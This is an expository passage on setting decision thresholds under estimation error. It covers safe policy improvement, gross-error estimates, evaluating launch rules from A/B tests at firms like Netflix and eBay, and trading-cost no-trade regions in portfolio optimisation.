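The guarantee is very loose at practical observation counts. One test used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. By the theorem's formula, keeping the allowance at 0.1 before crediting any estimated improvement would take about 33 million observations of every move in every square. Laroche and colleagues ran the algorithm with minimum counts such as 20. In their experiments, *safe* therefore describes the simulation results, which the theorem does little to explain. The later paper *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using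 Parametric Structure* (2025) describes computing the minimum count from the chosen allowance and confidence level, which ties it more closely to the guarantee.

The simulations drew a dataset and trained on it 100,000 times. On the grid, the usual method improved on the old policy on average. But it fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even with large datasets, because the old policy had rarely tried certain moves. With a high enough minimum count, the safe algorithm matched or beat the old policy even when averaged over its worst 1% of runs. Higher minimum counts made it more cautious.

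How much the safe algorithm gave up in missed gains depended on the quality of the old policy. In randomly generated environments where the old policy was close to random, the usual method was safe and had better average results. The safe algorithm missed gains on small datasets there because it copied a bad policy. When the old policy was nearly optimal, only the safe algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst runs. The value of an ordinary margin depends in the same way on how good the average option is.

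A strict cut-off also wastes information, since an action with 19 observations gets the same treatment as one with none. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead limits how far the new policy may move from the old one according to the uncertainty about each action. This method keeps a guarantee and outperformed the earlier algorithms in tests. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses knowledge of which situations are dangerous to rule out some actions in advance. This raised average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

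A lower confidence bound can also be used to decide whether to adopt the new policy at all. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider policies that assign a treatment to each patient or customer. They use part of the data to find several policies that perform almost equally well, and keep the existing treatment for people on whom these policies disagree. They then estimate the improvement on data they set aside, and adopt the new policy only if the lower bound on the improvement is above zero. People whose treatment stays the same add no noise to this comparison, so an improvement can be easier to confirm when the policy changes fewer treatments.

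In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method adopted a rule worse than the existing one at most 5% of the time. With at least 1,000 observations, it found improvements more often than the alternatives did, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, applying the same test to only the rule with the highest estimate worked better. Testing several candidates requires a stricter bound for each, which makes improvements harder to detect in a small sample.

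### When an estimate is too high to believe

All these rules assume that the decision maker knows how reliable each estimate is. Suppose instead that an estimate occasionally contains an unflagged gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point. Let true values follow a standard normal distribution, and let the estimation error have a standard deviation of 1 in 95% of cases and 10 in the other 5%.

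| Estimate | Chance that the estimate is one of the unreliable ones | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 27% | 1.47 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.08 |

The posterior mean rises to about 1.53 at an estimate of 3.6, then falls steeply. An estimate of 8 could only come from an extraordinary option or a large error, and large errors are far more common. If acting costs 0.5, the decision maker should act on estimates between about 1.01 and 5.12 and reject higher ones.

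Without the upper limit, about one accepted option in 16 would have an estimate above 5.12. These options have an average estimate of 11.5 but an average true value of 0.14, well below the cost of acting. Rejecting them raises the gain per opportunity from 0.085 to 0.091. A bettor whose largest apparent edges lose money may be making errors of this kind.

The rule needs an upper limit only because the decision maker can't tell which estimates are unreliable. If they could, the margin formula would give a threshold of 1 for reliable estimates and 50.5 for unreliable ones, with no upper limit for either. The best rule for unmarked estimates accepts again above 50.5, because an estimate that high exceeds both thresholds, but such estimates occur only about once in 80 million opportunities.

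The limit depends heavily on the size of the gross errors and less on how common they are. If only 1% of estimates were unreliable, the limit would rise from 5.1 to 5.8. If the unreliable estimates had an error standard deviation of 3 instead of 10, the posterior mean would still dip, but only to about 0.67, so acting would remain worthwhile at every estimate above the lower threshold.

With normal errors of known size, an upper limit is never right. For any two true values a and b, with b larger, the probability of seeing estimate x if the truth is b, divided by its probability if the truth is a, is

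exp[(b − a)(x − (a + b)/2) / S],

where S is the error variance. This ratio always rises with x, so a higher estimate always shifts belief toward higher true values. The posterior mean therefore rises too and can cross the cost of acting only once. Sudijono and colleagues prove that one threshold is enough for any distribution of true values, and for a decision maker with any increasing utility function. Chen and colleagues trace the underlying property to a 1956 paper by Karlin and Rubin.

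This argument fails for the mixture of errors. If the standard deviation is always 1, the odds favouring a true value of 2 over 0 are about 400 to 1 at an estimate of 4 and more than a million to 1 at an estimate of 8. With the occasional gross errors included, those odds are 27 to 1 at an estimate of 4 and only 1.15 to 1 at an estimate of 8.

Statisticians studied this effect as a way to stop stray observations from distorting an analysis. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) credits de Finetti with first noticing it in 1961. According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which the posterior expectation returns to the prior expectation as an observation becomes more extreme, so the observation's influence disappears. In 1979 O'Hagan found conditions that are easier to check.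 They involve errors with *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size increases. The mixture above behaves this way only up to a point, because its wide component is normal.

The form of the rule should depend on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. Andrade and O'Hagan explain that variances determine how much weight each source of information gets in ordinary cases, but the tails of the distributions determine it when the sources conflict. If true values have the heavier tails, a very high estimate is credible. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the true values follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, centred on zero with half its values between −1 and 1. An estimate of 8 then implies a true value of about 7.7. A few start-ups may return hundreds of times their cost, so an investor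 who imposes an upper limit suited to data-entry errors could lose most of the available profit.

Few decision makers know the tails of either distribution well, because extreme cases are rare. The theory is also incomplete. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) covers a broad class of regressions, but O’Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, found that the results available for their review did not cover models as complex as those in everyday use.

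A second measurement is often better than a fixed upper limit. In the mixture example, a single estimate of 5 gives a posterior mean of 0.61, barely above the cost of acting. If a second analyst, whose errors are independent of the first's, also estimates 5, the posterior mean rises to about 2.9, because two gross errors are unlikely to produce the same estimate. Agreement between two analysts who used the same faulty spreadsheet would not justify this increase, because both estimates could contain the same error.

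## Setting the threshold from past decisions

The margin formula requires the average value of the options, the spread of those values and the size of the estimation errors. Few organisations know these figures, but many can estimate them from their records or use the records to compare thresholds directly. Online companies have some of the best records because they run *A/B tests*. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its product to one randomly chosen group of users and the existing version to another, then compares the results. The company therefore has results for every change it tests, including those it rejects.

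### Why a rule looks good on its own data

Thresholds can't be compared reliably by applying each one to past tests and adding up the estimated effects of the changes it would have launched. The total will be too high, because it includes the errors that lifted some changes over the threshold. This method also can never show that a margin would help. If launching costs nothing, every change with a positive estimate adds to the total, so a threshold of zero always scores highest, even if every change in the pool does harm.

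The table shows the problem in the earlier worked example, where the average option loses 0.5, true values have a variance of 1 and errors have a variance of 4. The figures are expected gains per opportunity. The two middle columns use a data-splitting method explained below.

| Threshold | Scored on its own data | Split into two parts | Split into ten parts | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.664 | −0.086 | −0.040 | −0.032 |
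| 1 | 0.587 | −0.037 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.412 | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

When a threshold of zero is scored on the same data used to make the decisions, it appears to gain 0.664 per opportunity, but it actually loses 0.032. Running ten thousand tests of the same size instead of a hundred would make the estimated gain more precise, but it would still be close to 0.664. Larger tests would reduce the estimation errors themselves. With four times as many users in each test, the overstatement would fall from 0.70 to 0.27.

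Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, explain why this matters at Netflix. The company runs thousands of tests a year and can easily add more, but it has a limited number of subscribers to divide among them. Its records therefore grow mainly by adding tests rather than subscribers per test, which doesn't reduce the overstatement.

### Experiment splitting

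Chou and colleagues remove the overstatement by using separate users to choose a version and to score it:

1. Divide the users in each test at random into equal parts, called *folds*. Ten is a common number.
2. Set one fold aside and apply the decision rule to the users in the other nine, including any significance test that the rule requires.
3. Measure how well the chosen version did among the users in the fold set aside.
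4. Repeat the process with each of the other folds set aside in turn.
5. Average the results over all folds and all tests.

Splitting leaves a smaller bias in the opposite direction. With ten folds, the rule uses data from only nine-tenths of the users, so its choices are slightly worse than they would be with all of them, and the score is a little too low. With two folds, the rule uses data from only half of the users, and the bias can change which threshold looks best, because an estimate from half the users has twice the error variance and so needs twice the margin. In the table, the two-fold scores are highest at a threshold of 4, which actually earns less than half as much as a threshold of 2. The ten-fold scores rank the five thresholds almost correctly and put 2 first.

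Chou and colleagues suggest increasing the number of folds and checking whether the results change. They also prove that the bias can disappear on average if the number of users in each test follows a Poisson distribution, as it roughly would if a company enrolled a fixed share of visitors for a fixed period. Their calculation gives more weight to tests that happen to be larger, which exactly offsets the loss from leaving users out.

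Splitting is especially useful when a company bases decisions on a *proxy metric*, a measure that responds faster than the result the company wants. Netflix might use engagement as a proxy for how long people stay subscribed. If the group with the new version happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both engagement and retention will look better in that group, so launching based on engagement will seem to raise retention. A company that evaluates proxies on the same data used to compute them may then prefer one that mostly picks up this noise.

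The effect can be large even in big tests. In Chou and colleagues' main simulation, which has a million users per group, their formulas imply that the own-data score is twice the true return. The score from two folds is 23% too low, and the score from ten folds is about 3.5% too low.

They then compared launch rules on 123 past Netflix tests of features meant to increase engagement. Under the existing rule, Netflix launched the version with the largest statistically significant gain in an established proxy. The first alternative applied the same condition to a new proxy that combined several measures. The second was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy if the result was significant on either proxy. Netflix adopted the second alternative, which would have raised cumulative returns by about 33% according to the split-data estimate.

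The rule changed both the metric and the condition for launching, so the 33% improvement doesn't measure the effect of a lower margin alone. On the data used to choose it, the either-or rule looked far better than the rule that used only the new proxy. The two looked comparable once the data was split, so most of the improvement probably came from the better metric.

The figure is also uncertain. Its p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so it was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Chou and colleagues recommended the new launch rule anyway, because the likely gain was large and the change was easy to make. They had also tried several other rules that they do not report, and picking the highest-scoring of several rules brings back a mild form of the optimizer's curse. The method also assumes that the effect of one change does not depend on which others the company launches.

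### Correcting the score without splitting

Splitting requires data on individual users, but many organisations keep only an estimate and a standard error for each option. Chen and colleagues developed ASSURE for such records. The name stands for "almost SURE", where SURE is Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a 1981 technique for measuring an estimator's accuracy without knowing the true values.

The method relies on errors being normal. In that case, when a rule is scored on its own data, the expected overstatement per opportunity is the error variance times the density of estimates at the threshold. In the worked example, the density at zero is 0.174, so about 1.7% of estimates fall within 0.05 of zero. Multiplying 0.174 by the error variance of 4 gives an expected overstatement of 0.696. Subtracting this from the own-data score of 0.664 leaves a true gain of −0.032.

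The density of estimates near the threshold matters because a slightly different error would have moved those options to the other side. It is hard to measure with a few hundred options, because counting the estimates in a band around the threshold gives a biased answer if the band is wide and a noisy one if it is narrow. ASSURE instead weights the estimates with a wave-shaped function, and the resulting bias shrinks extremely fast as the band narrows. Chen and colleagues show that, for practical purposes, no exactly unbiased method exists, which is why ASSURE is only "almost" unbiased.

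A simpler alternative to ASSURE, the *coupled bootstrap*, imitates data splitting. The analyst adds random noise to an estimate to make one copy, and subtracts a rescaled version of the same noise to make another. The errors in the two copies are independent, so the analyst can use one to make a decision and the other to evaluate it. ASSURE has less bias in theory, but the two methods performed about equally well in simulations.

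Once the overstatement is removed, extra tests become useful again. The gap between ASSURE's threshold and the best one available shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of options. The method doesn't assume any particular distribution of true values, but it needs accurate standard errors.

Chen and colleagues applied ASSURE to 331 Netflix feature tests to find the best multiple of the standard error to use as a threshold. If launching cost nothing, the best multiple was close to zero. As they raised the assumed cost, the best rule generally became stricter. The usual 5% test was justified only when each launch cost about twice the median size of the effects.

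The published data behind these numbers contain effects and standard errors multiplied by different random factors to protect confidential information. The ASSURE correction depends on the standard errors, so the best threshold could be different in the real data. Chen and colleagues warn against taking the result literally and conclude only that a lenient threshold seems better than a strict one.

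### Lenient or strict tests

Other studies of product tests also favour lenient thresholds when launching is free. For a Netflix programme with five million users per test, Sudijono and colleagues found that the best one-sided p-value threshold was closer to 0.5, which corresponds to an estimate of exactly zero, than to 0.05. The 0.05 threshold would be best if launching cost about nine times the size of the average effect. They equate this cost roughly to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists, which they consider realistic for some ideas but not others.

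At eBay in 2016, Goldberg and Johndrow estimated that the average change lowered revenue by 0.02%. For a test with a typical standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the best threshold was an estimated gain of 0.04%, or a p-value of 0.45. They suggest that the customary, stricter p-value threshold of 0.05 might be a crude protection against repeated attempts. When a feature fails its test, the team often modifies it and tests it again, which gives it another chance to pass by luck. eBay tested about 99% of its features no more than nine times, and dividing 0.45 by nine gives 0.05.

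Combining the results of all attempts gives better protection. If the modifications make no real difference, each new test is another measurement of the same effect, so a feature with several poor results should need a very good result to pass. When Goldberg and Johndrow combined repeated tests this way, the best p-value threshold was 0.46, almost the same as before.

The case for leniency depends partly on how the effects are distributed. Sudijono and colleagues assumed a normal distribution when they calculated the loss from the 5% rule. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) found that the effects of changes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had extremely fat tails. According to a passage quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains. If a few ideas produce most of the gains, the exact threshold matters less, because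 even a strict one will usually accept them.

When tails are fat, the number of ideas tested matters more. A small test is enough to detect a very large effect, so Azevedo and colleagues recommend many small tests over a few large ones. An earlier draft of their paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), used about 1,505 Bing experiments, averaging around 20 million users each. It estimated that Bing could run 20% more experiments just by no longer screening ideas beforehand. That screening is also a threshold, and it uses much noisier estimates than the tests do.

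Fat tails also make past records less reliable. The average return over a hundred tests may depend mainly on whether they happened to include one of the rare successes, and neither splitting nor ASSURE can make up for successes missing from the records.

Kohavi and Chen made the case for stricter tests in 2024. They report that only about 10–20% of experiments typically succeed in improving the metrics that matter, so many apparent wins are false positives. Suppose that a share s of changes really work, and that a test passes 80% of those and 2.5% of the useless ones. The share of useless changes among those that pass is then

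0.025(1 − s) / [0.025(1 − s) + 0.8s].

In figures presented by Kohavi (2022), false positives make up 5.9% of significant results at Microsoft, where a third of experiments succeed, and 26.4% for Airbnb's search, where 8% do. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analyzed 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and found that about 70% of the changes had no effect. Those changes accounted for 18–25% of the results significant at the 5% level.

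These findings are compatible with the Netflix and eBay results. Launching a change that has no effect wastes only the work of launching it, so such false positives do no harm if launching takes no work. Kohavi and Chen argue that they do substantial harm in many areas of software. A useless feature takes work to build and makes the product harder to maintain. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much work a useless feature creates, which companies rarely measure well.

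An average false-positive rate is also a poor guide for setting the threshold, because results that barely pass are weaker evidence than the average win. In the model above, a change that barely reaches significance has a 71% chance of being a real improvement at Microsoft's success rate, but only a 29% chance at Airbnb's. Airbnb should launch such a change if the launch costs less than 29% of what a real improvement is worth. This calculation leaves out harmful changes, and including them would strengthen the case for caution.

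Kohavi and Chen propose extending selected experiments as well as using a stricter threshold. Extending them reduces false positives and makes real improvements easier to detect, for a small increase in running time.

### An audit for other kinds of decision

Most organisations cannot run thousands of randomised tests, and they never see how rejected options would have turned out. A common substitute is to fit a statistical model to past cases and use it to predict the missing outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that 53 of 55 recent papers in *Management Science* used this method when reporting the benefits of a new decision policy.

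In a simulated assignment of refugees to cities, no policy could produce more employment than random assignment, but the model-based method still estimated gains of around 60%. Using separate data to choose and evaluate the policy does not solve this problem. Models trained on different halves of the same records can share systematic errors, so a policy that exploits one model's errors also scores well under the other. A/B tests avoid this because the company measures every version directly.

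Evaluating a policy without such a model requires past decisions that were partly random, with known probabilities. An organisation can create these records itself with a simple audit:

1. Record every option at the time of the decision, including the rejected ones. Note the raw estimate, how reliable it is, the break-even point and the threshold.
2. Accept a small random share of the options below the threshold, and record the probability used. In later totals, an option accepted with a probability of 5% represents 20 similar ones.
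3. Measure the realised value of each accepted option, using data that played no part in the decision.
4. Group the options by apparent edge, and compare the average realised value in each group with the estimates and with the break-even point.

Accepting projects at random costs least when they are just below the threshold. With a threshold of 20, the factory manager could randomly accept five of the projects with an estimate of 10, at an average total cost of about $10,000. Accepting projects far below the threshold would cost more and provide less information about where it should be. If an option could do serious or irreversible harm, the manager should leave it out of the lottery, but she then learns nothing from the audit about options of that kind.

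In the worked example, a long-running audit would produce these averages:

| Estimate | Average estimate | Average realised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.47 | −0.11 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| 3 to 4 | 3.43 | 0.29 |
| Above 4 | 4.83 | 0.57 |

A threshold is too low if the accepted options closest to it lose on average. With a threshold of 1, options with estimates between 1 and 2 lose an average of 0.11. All accepted options together gain an average of 0.07, so an auditor who checked only that average would miss the problem.

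A threshold is too high if the randomly accepted options just below it do better than break-even. With a threshold of 4, those with estimates between 3 and 4 gain an average of 0.29. At the best threshold, 2, the options just above it do slightly better than break-even and those just below do slightly worse. Even then, the estimates in every accepted group are too high by more than 2.

Other patterns suggest that the rule has the wrong form. If options near the threshold do better than break-even when their estimates are reliable and worse when their estimates are noisy, the two kinds need different thresholds. If realised value rises with the estimate but falls in the highest group, some of the largest estimates probably contain gross errors, and the organisation should check them with a second measurement. If realised value is the same in every group, the estimates contain no useful information,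 so no threshold will help and the best policy is to accept or reject the whole pool according to its average.

Small samples can easily produce any of these patterns by chance. Even with perfect measurements of realised value, an auditor would need about 280 options with estimates between 1 and 2 for the average loss of 0.11 to be two standard errors from zero. The five randomly accepted factory projects would reveal only a very large mistake.

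Fitting a line to all the results makes better use of a small sample than judging each group separately. In the worked example, the line would follow the posterior mean and cross break-even at an estimate of about 2. An auditor can fit the line to the accepted options alone, but must then assume that it continues unchanged below the threshold. Randomly accepted cases test that assumption, but exceptions that managers make on a hunch do not, because the managers probably chose them for reasons the estimates leave out.

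## Trading costs and turnover penalties in portfolios

A product team usually decides once whether to launch a change, but an investor decides every month whether to keep the existing portfolio or change it, because new data keep changing the estimates. Trading costs act as a threshold for making a change, even if nobody meant them to guard against estimation errors. Researchers have studied how well this threshold works and whether investors should deliberately set a different one.

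### Why optimised portfolios magnify errors

The standard method, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, chooses the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. With one risky asset and cash, the investor chooses the share of wealth w to put in the asset, to maximise

μw − (γ/2)σ²w².

The best share, or target, is w* = μ/(γσ²), where μ is the asset's expected return above cash, σ² is the variance of its return, and γ measures the investor's dislike of risk.

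Suppose μ is 5% a year, the standard deviation σ is 20%, and γ is 2.5. The target is then 50% of wealth. But the investor has to estimate μ, and ten years of returns give an estimate with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. The target therefore has a standard error of 63 percentage points. An investor whose estimate is one standard error too high would borrow money to put 113% of their wealth in the asset. The target also moves when nothing about the asset has changed. If the investor re-estimates μ each month from the latest 120 months of returns, the target typically shifts by about 8 percentage points a month.

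With many assets, the method is subject to the optimizer's curse because it takes its largest positions where the estimates look best. If two similar stocks have slightly different estimated returns, buying the one with the higher estimate and shorting the other looks like a nearly riskless profit, and the method may bet heavily on a difference that is only noise.

Han (2019), in *How Much Should Portfolios Shrink?*, measured how much estimation error hurts portfolios, using simulations where the true distribution of returns was known. On a scale where cash scores 0 and the best possible portfolio scores 1, the Markowitz portfolio scored −1.07 when Han estimated it from 120 months of returns. With 240 months it scored 0.17, about the same as dividing the money equally among the assets and adjusting only the total amount invested.

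### How a proportional cost creates a no-trade region

Now suppose the investor already holds a share w₀ and pays a cost κ for each unit of wealth traded. The investor maximises

μw − (γ/2)σ²w² − κ|w − w₀|.

Ignoring the cost, the gain from one more unit of the asset is μ − γσ²w, which equals γσ²(w* − w). This gain is largest when the holding is far below the target, and it falls to zero at the target. Buying is worthwhile only while the gain exceeds κ, and the same reasoning applies to selling when the holding is too large. The best move is therefore to do nothing if the current share lies between

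w* − κ/(γσ²) and w* + κ/(γσ²).

This range is the *no-trade region*. In the example, a cost of 0.5% gives a region from 45% to 55%. An investor who holds 48% does nothing, and one who holds 30% buys until the share reaches 45%. Buying the last five points to reach the 50% target would cost twice as much as it gained.

The calculation compares the cost of trading with a full year of benefits. If the investor counted only one month of benefits, the gain from each trade would appear one-twelfth as large, and the no-trade region would stretch from −10% to 110%. An investor who reviews the portfolio monthly and weighs the whole cost against the coming month's benefits may therefore almost never trade.

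In *Multiperiod portfolio optimization with multiple risky assets and general transaction costs*, Mei, DeMiguel and Nogales (2016) worked out the no-trade region for any number of assets. It is a parallelogram, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, centred on the target portfolio. It widens when trading costs rise and narrows when the investor has a longer horizon or is more averse to risk. If two assets are positively correlated, the region slopes so that too much of one can make up for too little of the other.

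They also measured how much utility an investor loses by choosing the wrong horizon, using 15 commodity futures, a trading cost of 0.5% and a horizon of 22 trading days. An investor who weighed the trading cost against only one day of benefits never left the starting portfolio and lost 60% of the attainable utility. An investor who ignored trading costs lost 49%. They calculated both losses as if the estimated returns were correct, so the figures leave out the benefit of trading less on bad estimates.

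Since the target depends on the estimate, the no-trade region also determines how far the estimate must move before the investor trades. An investor who holds 50% trades only if the estimated return falls below 4.5% or rises above 5.5%. A typical month's noise moves the estimate by 0.8 percentage points, so the region prevents trades on many small changes but not on most of the accumulated error.

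### A quadratic cost slows every trade

Large trades often push the price against the trader, so the cost per unit rises with the size of the trade. A common simplification is a quadratic cost, (β/2)(w − w₀)². The best new holding is then a weighted average of the target and the current holding:

w = (γσ²w* + βw₀) / (γσ² + β).

If β equals γσ², which is 0.1 in the example, the investor moves halfway to the target. A holding of 30% becomes 40%, and a holding of 48% becomes 49%. The investor trades whenever the holding is off target, because a very small trade costs almost nothing per unit. Mei and colleagues prove that, with any cost that grows faster than the amount traded, an investor who starts away from the target should trade in every period but never reach it. Splitting a large trade into smaller ones reduces such a cost but not a proportional one.

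An investor facing proportional trading costs ignores small changes in an estimate but responds to nearly all of a large one. With quadratic costs, the investor responds to every change gradually, over several periods. If a change was noise, later data may reverse it before the investor has traded much.

### Why a trading cost resembles a correction for error

Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel (2018) proved in *A Robust Perspective on Transaction Costs in Portfolio Optimization* that including a trading cost leads to the same portfolio as each of three methods for dealing with estimation error.

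One method is to judge every trade by its worst case. Suppose the investor believes that the true expected return is within κ of the estimate μ. The worst case is μ − κ when buying and μ + κ when selling, so each unit traded looks worse by κ than it would under the estimate. Changing the holding from w₀ to w therefore carries a deduction of κ|w − w₀|, which is exactly the form of a proportional trading cost.

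With several assets, a proportional cost corresponds to a box of possible expected returns, in which each asset's estimate may be wrong by up to κ. A quadratic cost corresponds to an ellipsoid whose size depends on how far the portfolio moves. If trading costs are larger for riskier assets in the way some economists consider realistic, this ellipsoid has the same shape as the usual statistical confidence region for average returns. Fixing the ellipsoid in advance also creates a no-trade region, which a quadratic cost doesn't.

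The second method uses regression to find the Markowitz portfolio. The investor chooses the weights that keep the portfolio's past returns as close as possible to a constant, for a given average return. The trading cost then becomes a penalty on weights that differ from the current ones. A proportional penalty resembles the *lasso*, a technique that sets many small coefficients to exactly zero. A quadratic penalty resembles *ridge regression*, which shrinks all coefficients without eliminating any.

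The third is Bayesian. The investor has a prior that the best portfolio is probably close to the current one, and after seeing the data picks the portfolio most likely to be best. A proportional cost corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at the current portfolio, and a quadratic cost corresponds to a normal distribution centered on it.

The theorem doesn't imply that the actual trading cost provides the right amount of protection. The protection depends on the period over which the investor charges the cost, an accounting choice that has nothing to do with the quality of the estimates. In the one-asset example, a cost of 0.5% charged against a year's return protects against errors of up to 0.5 percentage points, but the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, so a range that narrow would contain the true return only about 6% of the time. If the investor charges the same cost against one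 month's return, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, and the range contains the true monthly return about two-thirds of the time.

An investor can also allow for estimation error and trading costs separately. If trading is free but the expected return may be wrong by 1 percentage point, the worst-case method gives a no-trade region from 40% to 60%. Adding a trading cost of 0.5% widens the region, which then runs from 35% to 65%. *No-transaction bounds and estimation risk* (Golosnoy, 2010) also derives bounds that reflect both estimation error and trading costs, for an investor who uses shrinkage to handle the error.

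### Trading costs and the covariance matrix

Investors also have to estimate the *covariance matrix*, which contains the variance of each asset and records how the assets move together. Hautsch and Voigt (2017), in *Large-Scale Portfolio Allocation Under Transaction Costs and Model Uncertainty*, show that trading costs correct errors in this matrix too. For one asset, the quadratic cost expands to

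(β/2)w² − βw₀w + a constant.

The first term has the same form as the penalty for risk, so the investor acts as if the variance were higher by β/γ. The second term acts like a higher expected return on an asset the investor already owns. With many assets, the cost adds β/γ to every variance and leaves the covariances unchanged. This shrinks the covariance matrix toward one in which all assets are uncorrelated and equally risky.

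The adjustment matters when there are many assets and little data. Hautsch and Voigt used 308 US stocks from 2007 to 2017 and estimated the covariance matrix from the latest 500 days of returns. With so many stocks, some combinations look almost riskless by chance, and the optimiser gives them large weights. Raising every variance by the same small amount increases the estimated risk of those combinations.

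Hautsch and Voigt measured performance by the *Sharpe ratio*, here the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, without first subtracting the return on cash as many studies do. Ignoring costs when choosing the portfolio gave an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.21. Including a quadratic cost of one basis point, or 0.01%, raised it to 0.51. Such a small cost takes little from returns, so they attribute the improvement largely to the steadier matrix. The effect was much weaker when they had already shrunk the matrix by a standard method.

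Their main test rebalanced portfolios of 250 stocks daily, at a realistic proportional cost of 50 basis points. An investor who used one of the forecasting models without considering costs would have turned $100 into less than one cent in under ten years. A second investor, who used the same model but considered costs, would have earned about 6.5% a year and traded on only 14% of days. The second investor's Sharpe ratio was 0.39, against 0.22 for a portfolio rebalanced to equal weights every day. Much of the second investor's advantage over the first comes from avoiding ruinous trading costs, which any limit on daily trading would also have reduced.

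### When including costs made results worse

In *Markowitz portfolios under transaction costs*, Ledoit and Wolf (2025) criticize most academic studies for either ignoring trading costs or modeling them unrealistically. Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel charged every strategy 50 basis points on everything it traded, regardless of the cost used to choose its portfolio.

They used five sets of monthly US stock returns. Four covered 1963 to 2013 and contained groups of stocks sorted by industry or by company size and *book-to-market ratio* (the accounting value of a company divided by its market value). The fifth covered 1968 to 2005 and contained 25 individual stocks drawn at random each year. Each month, they estimated the portfolios from the previous 120 months and recorded the next month's return.

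Some strategies included the actual cost of 50 basis points in the objective. Others used a penalty whose strength was set by building portfolios from nine-tenths of the 120 months and testing them on the remaining tenth. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios after costs for the *minimum-variance portfolio*, which doesn't require estimating expected returns.

| Assets | Costs ignored | Actual cost included | Calibrated proportional penalty | Calibrated quadratic penalty |
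|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 industries | 0.301 | 0.296 | 0.328 | 0.323 |
| 48 industries | 0.117 | 0.096 | 0.151 | 0.235 |
| 6 size and book-to-market groups | 0.348 | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.348 |
| 25 size and book-to-market groups | 0.312 | 0.306 | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| 25 individual stocks | 0.378 | 0.399 | 0.398 | 0.400 |

Including the actual cost lowered the Sharpe ratio in four of the five datasets, and again in four of the five when Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel ruled out short selling. The calibrated quadratic penalty did at least as well as ignoring costs in every dataset, and statistically significantly better at the 10% level in three.

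Including the actual cost often stopped trading almost completely. With the 25 size and book-to-market groups, the minimum-variance portfolio traded 81% of its value each month without costs in the calculation and only 0.08% with them. With the calibrated penalties, it traded 1.5% and 6.4%. Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel explain that a portfolio with almost no trading keeps its earliest weights regardless of later data. The short horizon probably contributed, because the objective counted the full cost of each trade but only one month of its benefits.

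For portfolios that also used estimated expected returns, including the actual trading cost helped in four of the five datasets. With the 10 industries, it raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.07 to 0.21. Estimates of expected returns are much noisier, so stronger protection was useful. Even the full cost was sometimes far too weak. With 48 industries, the portfolio still traded more than 16 times its value each month.

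Adding trading costs back to the reported average returns shows roughly how much of the improvement came from better portfolios and how much from lower costs. For the 25 size and book-to-market groups, the minimum-variance portfolio that ignored costs had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.42 before costs, compared with about 0.38 for the version with the calibrated quadratic penalty. The 48 industries were the only one of the five datasets where the penalty clearly improved the minimum-variance portfolio before costs. In the other four, most of the penalty's benefit came from lower trading costs, and little from removing estimation errors.

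The same calculation gives mixed results for portfolios that used estimated expected returns. Before costs, the calibrated quadratic penalty raised the Sharpe ratio from about 0.14 to 0.26 for the 10 industries but lowered it from about 0.31 to 0.05 for the 25 size and book-to-market groups. The estimates for the 25 groups evidently contained useful information, which the penalty removed along with the noise.

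Hautsch and Voigt also found that the best penalty can differ from the actual cost. In their data, a penalty of 25 basis points gave the highest Sharpe ratios even when the actual cost was much higher. An investor should therefore start with a penalty equal to the actual cost and test others on past data, deducting the actual cost from returns in every test.

### The current portfolio may be the mistake

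A turnover penalty keeps the investor close to the current portfolio. This is sensible if the current portfolio is good, but that portfolio may only reflect last month's estimation errors. Han argues that investors should instead penalise distance from a fixed portfolio that doesn't depend on estimates, such as one with equal amounts in every asset.

Suppose the investor moves halfway from an anchor to the estimated best portfolio each month. If the anchor is a fixed portfolio, this halves the effect of errors in the estimated weights and cuts the resulting variance by 75%. If the anchor is the current portfolio, the new holding is an average of past targets, with half the weight on this month's, a quarter on last month's and so on. Averaging works well only if the errors are independent, but two consecutive 120-month estimation windows share 119 months, so their errors are nearly the same.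 The variance caused by errors in expected returns therefore falls by only about 1%.

The drawback of a fixed anchor is that the investor stays halfway between equal weights and the estimated best portfolio forever, even if the estimates become very accurate. If the anchor is the current portfolio, the holdings eventually catch up with the target as long as it is stable.

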